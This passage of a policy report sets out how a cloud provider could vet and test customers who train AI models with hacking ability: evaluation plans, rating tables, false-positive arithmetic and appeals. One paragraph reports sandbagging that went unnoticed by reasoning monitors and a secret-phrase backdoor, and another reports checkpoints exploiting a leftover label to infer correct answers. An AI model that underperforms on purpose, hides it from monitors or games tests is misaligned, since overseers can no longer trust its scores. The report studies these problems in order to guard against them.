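This arrangement does not prove which model is answering, so a dishonest customer could connect the evaluator to a weaker one. Running the test inside protected hardware could prevent this by proving which file was loaded. It could also keep the questions secret from the customer, who might otherwise train on them, and the weights secret from the evaluator. However, the model in the example is too big for an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and this protection is so far established only for a single chip. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would make them fit, but might weaken the model and lower its score. For now, it is simpler for the provider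 to load the checkpoint itself while the customer and evaluator watch.

### Why a low score can mislead

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a score that is too low. In its set of short tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold so that it can compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could achieve should use a larger token budget.

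A model can also fail a range because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill, and AISI's tests can't distinguish the two, as The Decoder points out. A human attacker could supply the plan and leave the technical steps to the model, so the tester should record which steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes.

A score from an early checkpoint may be too low because training has not finished. Reinforcement learning can also speed up once a model begins to succeed regularly, so the tester should not assume a flat score in the first ten days will stay flat.

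Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. OpenAI normally monitors the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. But when the company pushed Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without the monitors noticing, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This does not show that Astra underperforms by its own choice. For a provider, the more immediate worry is a customer that trains a model to underperform on tests, for example by teaching it to attack only if the prompt contains a secret phrase.

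To check whether the customer's model is scoring below its real ability, the tester can run the same tests on the public starting model. A lower score from the customer's model would be suspicious, since a month of security practice should not make a model worse at security. The tester can also give both models a little extra training on worked examples, such as the CTF-Dojo records. If the customer's model then improves far more than the starting model does, it may already have had skills that the earlier tests didn't show. No published study shows how reliably this would catch a customer who had prepared for it.

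High scores can be wrong as well. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a label that the testers had left in the software let some interim checkpoints infer how many of the answers were correct. Somebody therefore has to read the logs of successful attempts before anyone acts on a high score.

### A test plan for the example

The provider should agree on the tests with the company before training starts, name an outside evaluator in the contract, and have the evaluator run the tests on the provider's machines. The evaluator should test the model with both the company's penetration-testing software and the evaluator's own scaffold, and keep the better result.

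| When | What to test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The 70-billion-parameter starting model, on every test | To have something to compare later scores with |
| Days 10 and 20 | Short exercises and about 20 recent software flaws | To notice a jump while the run can still be stopped |
| After any change that reopens the assessment | The same short tests | The earlier result may no longer apply |
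| After training | The final weights, on the short tests, current software with no planted flaw, and a cyber range | This is the model that the company will take away |

The evaluator should give the model ten attempts at the range, or 30 if it nearly finishes. A range like The Last Ones suits this model better than a harder one like Zero Energy, because a 70-billion-parameter model would probably fail the harder range from start to finish and the evaluator would learn very little. If the model regularly finishes the easier range, the evaluator can move on to a harder one.

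The computing would be cheap. Ten attempts at 100 million tokens each come to a billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, running the model takes:

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

Chips often run a finished model much less efficiently than they train one. Assuming 5 per cent utilisation, the tests would take about 790 chip-hours, equivalent to using two of the cluster's 128 machines for two days. That would cost roughly $2,000 at the rental price in the example. Staff would cost more, since two specialists working on the tests for ten days at $2,000 a day each would cost $40,000, or about 2 per cent of the price of the run. This estimate assumes the evaluator already has a range, and building one can take months. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

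The weights should stay on the provider's machines until the evaluator has finished the final tests, because once the company downloads them, it can continue training elsewhere, and the test results would no longer describe the model it has. The contract should therefore allow about a week after day 30 and say who pays for storage. If the company wants to use its model in the meantime, it can do so on the provider's cloud, as long as the provider keeps the limit on outgoing data in place.

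## Combining the evidence into a decision

A test result alone doesn't settle whether to start a run, interrupt it or let the customer export the weights. By this stage the provider also has identity documents, an estimate of the run's size, a training plan and hardware records. These vary in reliability and help answer different questions, so the provider needs a consistent way to act on them. The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence so far. No provider appears to have tried it, and the boundaries between its levels are matters of judgement.

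### Two ratings and one response

1. Look for a legal bar. If the customer is on a sanctions list, or the run needs a licence that nobody has obtained, the provider stops there, whatever it thinks of the model.
2. Rate the model's potential capability. It is low if the model will probably be no better at attacks than those anyone can download, medium if it could beat them at something attackers find hard, such as developing exploits, and high if it could also carry out a whole attack on a simulated network or write exploits for newly published flaws.
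3. Rate concern about the customer. It is low if the identity, owners, money and purpose all check out, medium if something important remains unexplained, and high if there is specific evidence of deception or hostile intent, such as forged documents or a link to an earlier attack.
4. Record whether confidence in each rating is good or poor, and name the fact most likely to change it.
5. Choose a response from the table and set a date for the next review.

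| Potential capability | Low concern | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Proceed | Ask for more | Refuse, and report where the law allows |
| Medium | Set conditions | Ask for more before the start, or pause a run already under way | Refuse, and report where the law allows |
| High | Set strict conditions and bring in an outside assessor | Pause until an outside assessor or the government has looked at the case | Refuse, and report where the law allows |

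A single risk score, though simpler, could be the same for a respected laboratory training a very capable model and a known criminal training a weak one. Tests and security conditions suit the laboratory but would do little about the criminal, whose account the provider should close.

Ideally, one person rates the model and another rates the customer, so that an alarming training plan doesn't make an honest company look suspicious. In the example, the plan to build a penetration-testing model counts towards the model's capability. It adds to concern about the customer only if the company can't show that it does penetration testing.

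If the provider has little confidence in a rating, it should ask for the information that would settle it. If it can't get that information in time, it should respond as if the rating were one level higher. But doubt alone should never raise the level of concern to high, because refusing customers for lack of information would exclude many new companies.

The conditions are those from the earlier steps: tests before the weights leave, protection of the weights against theft, and limits on what the cluster can reach. A customer that won't accept them doesn't get the chips. A pause delays the run, but the customer loses little work because it can resume from a checkpoint. At the assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the cluster in the example costs about $61,000 a day, so the contract should specify who pays while it is idle. It would be fair for the provider to pay if its suspicion was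 wrong.

Because US privacy law restricts reports to the government, the contract should include the customer's consent to them.

### Comparison with earlier schemes

The 2024 proposed rule contained a list of responses too, but for a different purpose. A provider could have avoided the rule's identity checks by setting up a programme to deter abuse of its servers. When such a provider noticed a red flag, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that it might:

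- monitor the account or contact the customer
- change passwords, or reopen the account under a new number
- accept only trusted methods of payment
- reject a new account, or suspend or close an existing one
- notify the police
- decide that no response was necessary

The Bureau left providers to decide which response fits each flag. The listed measures include new passwords, which help when somebody has stolen an account, but none involves testing a model or controlling its weights. The programme would not have exempted providers from reporting AI training.

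The proposal's treatment of foreign resellers comes closer to a graduated scheme. If a reseller seemed to be ignoring the reporting rules, the provider would have had to notify it and ask for evidence of compliance. If the problem continued, the provider would have had to suspend service until it received adequate assurances. A provider could treat a customer that breaks a condition in the same way. However, if the model weights may be about to leave the provider's systems, it should suspend service before asking for evidence.

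Heim and colleagues go further when they describe the provider as an enforcer. Their examples include denying computing power to a developer that lacks a required licence and disabling a system that is out of control. But the first example assumes that a government has already decided who may train which models. The United States doesn't license AI developers in this way, so a provider that uses the table has to make that judgement itself or find someone else to make it.

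### Why most flags will be wrong

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, 10 of whom intend to misuse the models they train. Its check catches 80 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are all assumptions, since nobody appears to have published error rates for detecting such customers.

abusers flagged = 10 × 0.80 = 8

harmless customers flagged = 9,990 × 0.03 ≈ 300

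share of flags that are right = 8 ÷ (8 + 300) ≈ 2.6%

So although the check sounds fairly accurate, 97 per cent of the customers it flags are false positives. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Abusers flagged | Harmless customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 300 | 2.6% |
| Only 1 abuser | 0.8 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 abusers | 80 | 297 | 21% |
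| The check catches every abuser | 10 | 300 | 3.2% |
| It wrongly flags 0.3% | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| A second, independent check with the same error rates | 6.4 | 9 | 42% |
| A second check that wrongly confirms 30% of the harmless flags | 6.4 | 90 | 6.6% |

Cutting false flags by 90% improves the result far more than catching every abuser, which barely helps. The number of abusers matters just as much as the false flags, but the provider doesn't know that number.

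A second check helps a great deal if the provider acts only on customers that fail both, although it then misses 3.6 abusers on average instead of 2. Most of the benefit disappears if the two checks are wrong about the same customers. A new foreign company may fail both a registry search and an ownership check because its home country keeps poor records. A call to one of its past clients would be closer to an independent check. Testing the model doesn't count as a second check, because a high score is no evidence that the customer is dishonest.

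If the provider refused everyone who failed the single check, it would turn away about 37 honest customers for each abuser. That would make sense only if stopping one abuser prevented more harm than 37 wrongful refusals caused. This might be true for a model that could help to shut down a hospital network, but it almost certainly isn't for a model no better than one anyone can download for free. Refusing an abuser also prevents less harm than it seems to, because the abuser may rent from another provider.

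Asking questions is much cheaper. If each of the 308 flags took half a working day to investigate, one employee could investigate them all in 154 working days, which is less than a year.

### Three decisions

The first case is the example, assuming that checks on the company's investor, owners and testers found no problems. The other two are also hypothetical. In the second, a well-known laboratory wants 40,000 H100s for 180 days to pre-train a general-purpose model. In the third, a national weather service wants 10,000 H100s for 60 days to train a forecasting model on weather records.

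| Customer | Potential capability | Concern | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration-testing company | Low with poor confidence, so treated as medium | Low, good confidence | Set conditions |
| Large laboratory | High, good confidence | Low, good confidence | Set strict conditions and bring in an outside assessor |
| Weather service | Low, good confidence | Low, good confidence | Proceed |

The forecast for the penetration-testing company's model was modest but uncertain, so the provider should let the run start under the conditions for a medium rating. The provider confirms which model the company is starting from, blocks unapproved traffic out of the cluster, and has an evaluator test the final weights before the company downloads them.

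The final test result is the fact most likely to change this decision. If the model is no better than a free one, the company can take it without further conditions. If it regularly finishes a simulated network attack that free models can't, its capability rating rises to high. The weights should then stay where they are until an outside assessor has reviewed the results and the company's security. The company may object that it has paid for a model it can't take, so the contract has to state this possibility before the run begins. If an investor refused to identify itself before the run, concern would rise to medium, and the provider should hold the order until it gets an answer.

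A licence might also be required if the provider planned to use chips in a data centre abroad. The November 2026 rule covers customers that train or supply models for companies headquartered in restricted countries, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule could therefore apply even if the customer were headquartered elsewhere, for example if it were building the model for a Chinese client.

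At 40 per cent utilisation, the large laboratory's run would take about 2.5 × 10^26 operations and cost roughly $430 million. The laboratory expects its model to be among the best at programming, and such a model can become very good at attacks without security training, as Claude Mythos Preview did. The laboratory's good reputation doesn't lower the capability rating. It also doesn't remove the need for network limits, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a respected company.

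The laboratory probably has better testers than the provider, so the provider should ask for the laboratory's results and an outside evaluator's instead of running its own tests. If the laboratory forecast only modest programming ability, a medium rating might be enough. If it planned to publish the weights, the final tests would have to be completed before it released them. A provider may find it hard to insist on any of this with a customer worth $430 million.

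The weather service's model can't write an exploit, because it only takes in temperatures and pressures and produces forecasts. This is true even though the run takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly 20 times as many as the example and twice the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. The provider can confirm that it is a weather model by reading the service's published research and watching the service load a checkpoint and produce a forecast. The provider should also check that this model plausibly accounts for most of the chip-hours.

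If the service started from a language model or added large amounts of text and code to its data, the model might be able to write programs, and the provider would have to rate it again.

The US chip rule of November 2026 exempts recommender systems on similar grounds. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they "do not pose the same national security threat". The same could be true of a weather model if cyberattacks were the only concern, but weather forecasts also have military uses. The provider could also ask the weather service to confirm in writing that it will train nothing else.

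### Who pays for mistakes

When a provider fails to catch an abuser, the victims of the attack suffer most of the harm, and they have no say in the contract. The provider loses some reputation and perhaps pays a fine, but it has already received its fee. A purely commercial provider would therefore spend too little on finding abusers.

A provider may also refuse too many small customers. A scandal would hurt a very large company far more than losing a $1.8 million order, so the employee who decides is safer refusing a start-up they have doubts about. With a $430 million customer, the employee is under pressure to approve the order. If this is right, providers will be strictest with the customers whose models are usually less capable.

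That strictness would hurt new security firms most, because they have short records and want models that look dangerous. Their clients would suffer too, because attackers would be the first to find the flaws in their networks. An established firm with accreditation and a legal department would have much less trouble.

Some customers who are refused or made to wait would move abroad. BSA warned that greater use of foreign providers would make malicious activity harder to identify and disrupt, and would hurt the US economy. It wanted providers to be allowed to open accounts before finishing identity checks, because foreign competitors would not make customers wait. That is reasonable for an ordinary account but risky for one with access to a thousand accelerators. As a compromise, a new customer could set up its software on one machine while the provider finishes its checks.

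Heim and colleagues also think oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell to foreign governments and other public bodies. A single provider can't make other countries adopt similar rules, but it can keep its demands on customers proportionate to the model's likely capability, so that few honest customers have a reason to leave.

A careful review creates another risk for the customers who stay, because the provider needs details of the training plan to rate a model accurately, and those details may be the customer's most valuable secrets. BSA, arguing that records should be kept for less time, pointed out that a company holding such information becomes a target for thieves. The provider should therefore let reviewers read the most sensitive parts of a plan on the customer's own system, and it should keep only the reviewers' conclusions.

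### When the provider has a stake

Cloud providers often have financial interests in the companies they would judge. Heim and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. If a provider that has invested in a developer finds the developer's run too dangerous, it lowers the value of its stake in the developer.

A provider may also compete with its customer. Suppose the provider in the example sells its own AI tool for finding security flaws. It could delay the customer by asking for one more test, or learn from the customer's training plan. The customer would have no way to know whether the provider had done either.

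Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already looking into such partnerships when Heim and colleagues wrote their proposal. Heim and colleagues expected it to have little effect on competition because it would cover only workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. Reviews of $1.8 million orders would affect many more companies, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

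Separating the reviewers from the sales and product teams would help. Reviewers should not earn bonuses from the order or help build competing products. These safeguards may be enough for a routine approval. If the provider owns part of the customer or sells a competing product, an outside assessor should make any decision that depends on the model's capability. The provider should still be able to pause the run in an emergency, but the assessor should review the pause within a day or two.

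### Who should make the judgement

The best argument for leaving the decision to the provider is speed. The provider controls the machines, and a customer can copy the model's weights off them in minutes. The provider can also act under its contract without proving a crime. If it refuses an honest customer, that customer can try another provider, whereas a government refusal could apply to every provider in the country.

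The argument against letting providers decide is that they are badly placed to judge most of what matters. They usually can't inspect a customer's code and data, few employ people who can test a model's attack skills, and they don't have the information about attackers that intelligence agencies have. Providers are also unelected, and two of them could reach opposite decisions about the same company.

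If the provider only gathered facts, a government or outside assessor could make the decision and apply one standard to everyone. The 2026 US chip rule divides the work in roughly this way, with companies checking who owns and controls their customers and the Bureau of Industry and Security deciding on licence applications case by case. The Bureau lists cyber-espionage among the dangers of advanced models, so it could in principle consider a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But it would not see most of the dangerous runs by customers without links to the restricted countries.

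A government also has its own interests. It might favour domestic companies or want a capable attack model for its spies. An independent assessor avoids some of these problems, but it depends on fees and may have no legal power to stop anyone.

Customers could report on their own training runs, but the provider would still have to check their statements against its own records. Heim and colleagues doubt that self-reporting is always reliable, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

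For now, it is probably best to divide the decision among the provider, an outside assessor and governments. The provider should decide what it can establish itself, such as whether the customer is who it claims to be and whether the customer has broken a condition. The outside assessor should rate capability whenever the provisional rating is medium or high. Governments should set the standard and decide cases that depend on secret intelligence. This works only if the assessor can answer within days. If the answer takes two months, the rental will already be over, and the provider will have had to make the decision itself.

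### Records and appeals

An outsider reviewing a decision needs to know what the provider knew at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was sound. The file should contain both ratings, the confidence in each, the evidence behind them, the conditions, any conflict of interest and the name of the person responsible. It should also explain why a milder response would not have been enough. The 2024 proposal would have required the Commerce Secretary to consider a similar question before restricting a foreign person's access to US cloud services.

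Under that proposal, providers would have had to record how they verified each foreign customer and resolved any discrepancies, and keep those records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. BSA wanted a limit of 90 days. Two years is better for records of the provider's decision, because a model may cause harm long after the rental ends. The provider can delete its copies of the training plan much sooner and keep only a digital fingerprint to check any copy the customer produces later.

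A refused customer should get written reasons and a chance to answer them. BSA asked for a deadline, documented reasons and an appeal when the government denied a provider an exemption, and a provider's customers can fairly ask for the same. The proposal gave companies facing a civil penalty 30 days to object, followed by up to 30 days for a decision, which would be far too slow for a 30-day rental. A limit of five working days would be more useful, and the reviewer should have had no part in the first decision.

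The provider may have to withhold some reasons, for example if they would show an attacker how to avoid detection, but an independent auditor should still see them. Refusals should expire, because a start-up that had no record last year may have a good one now. Under the 2024 proposal, the government's restrictions on foreign customers would have lapsed after 365 days unless it renewed them.

Each year, the provider should publish how many customers it flagged, questioned, paused and refused, and how many decisions it reversed on appeal. These figures would give outsiders a first estimate of how often it wrongly flags honest customers. Missed abusers are much harder to count. With the numbers assumed earlier, about 9,692 customers pass the single check, including two abusers. An auditor who investigated 100 of them at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of picking an abuser. It would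 be more informative to hire people to pose as dishonest customers, with false owners and a plausible story, and count how many get the chips.
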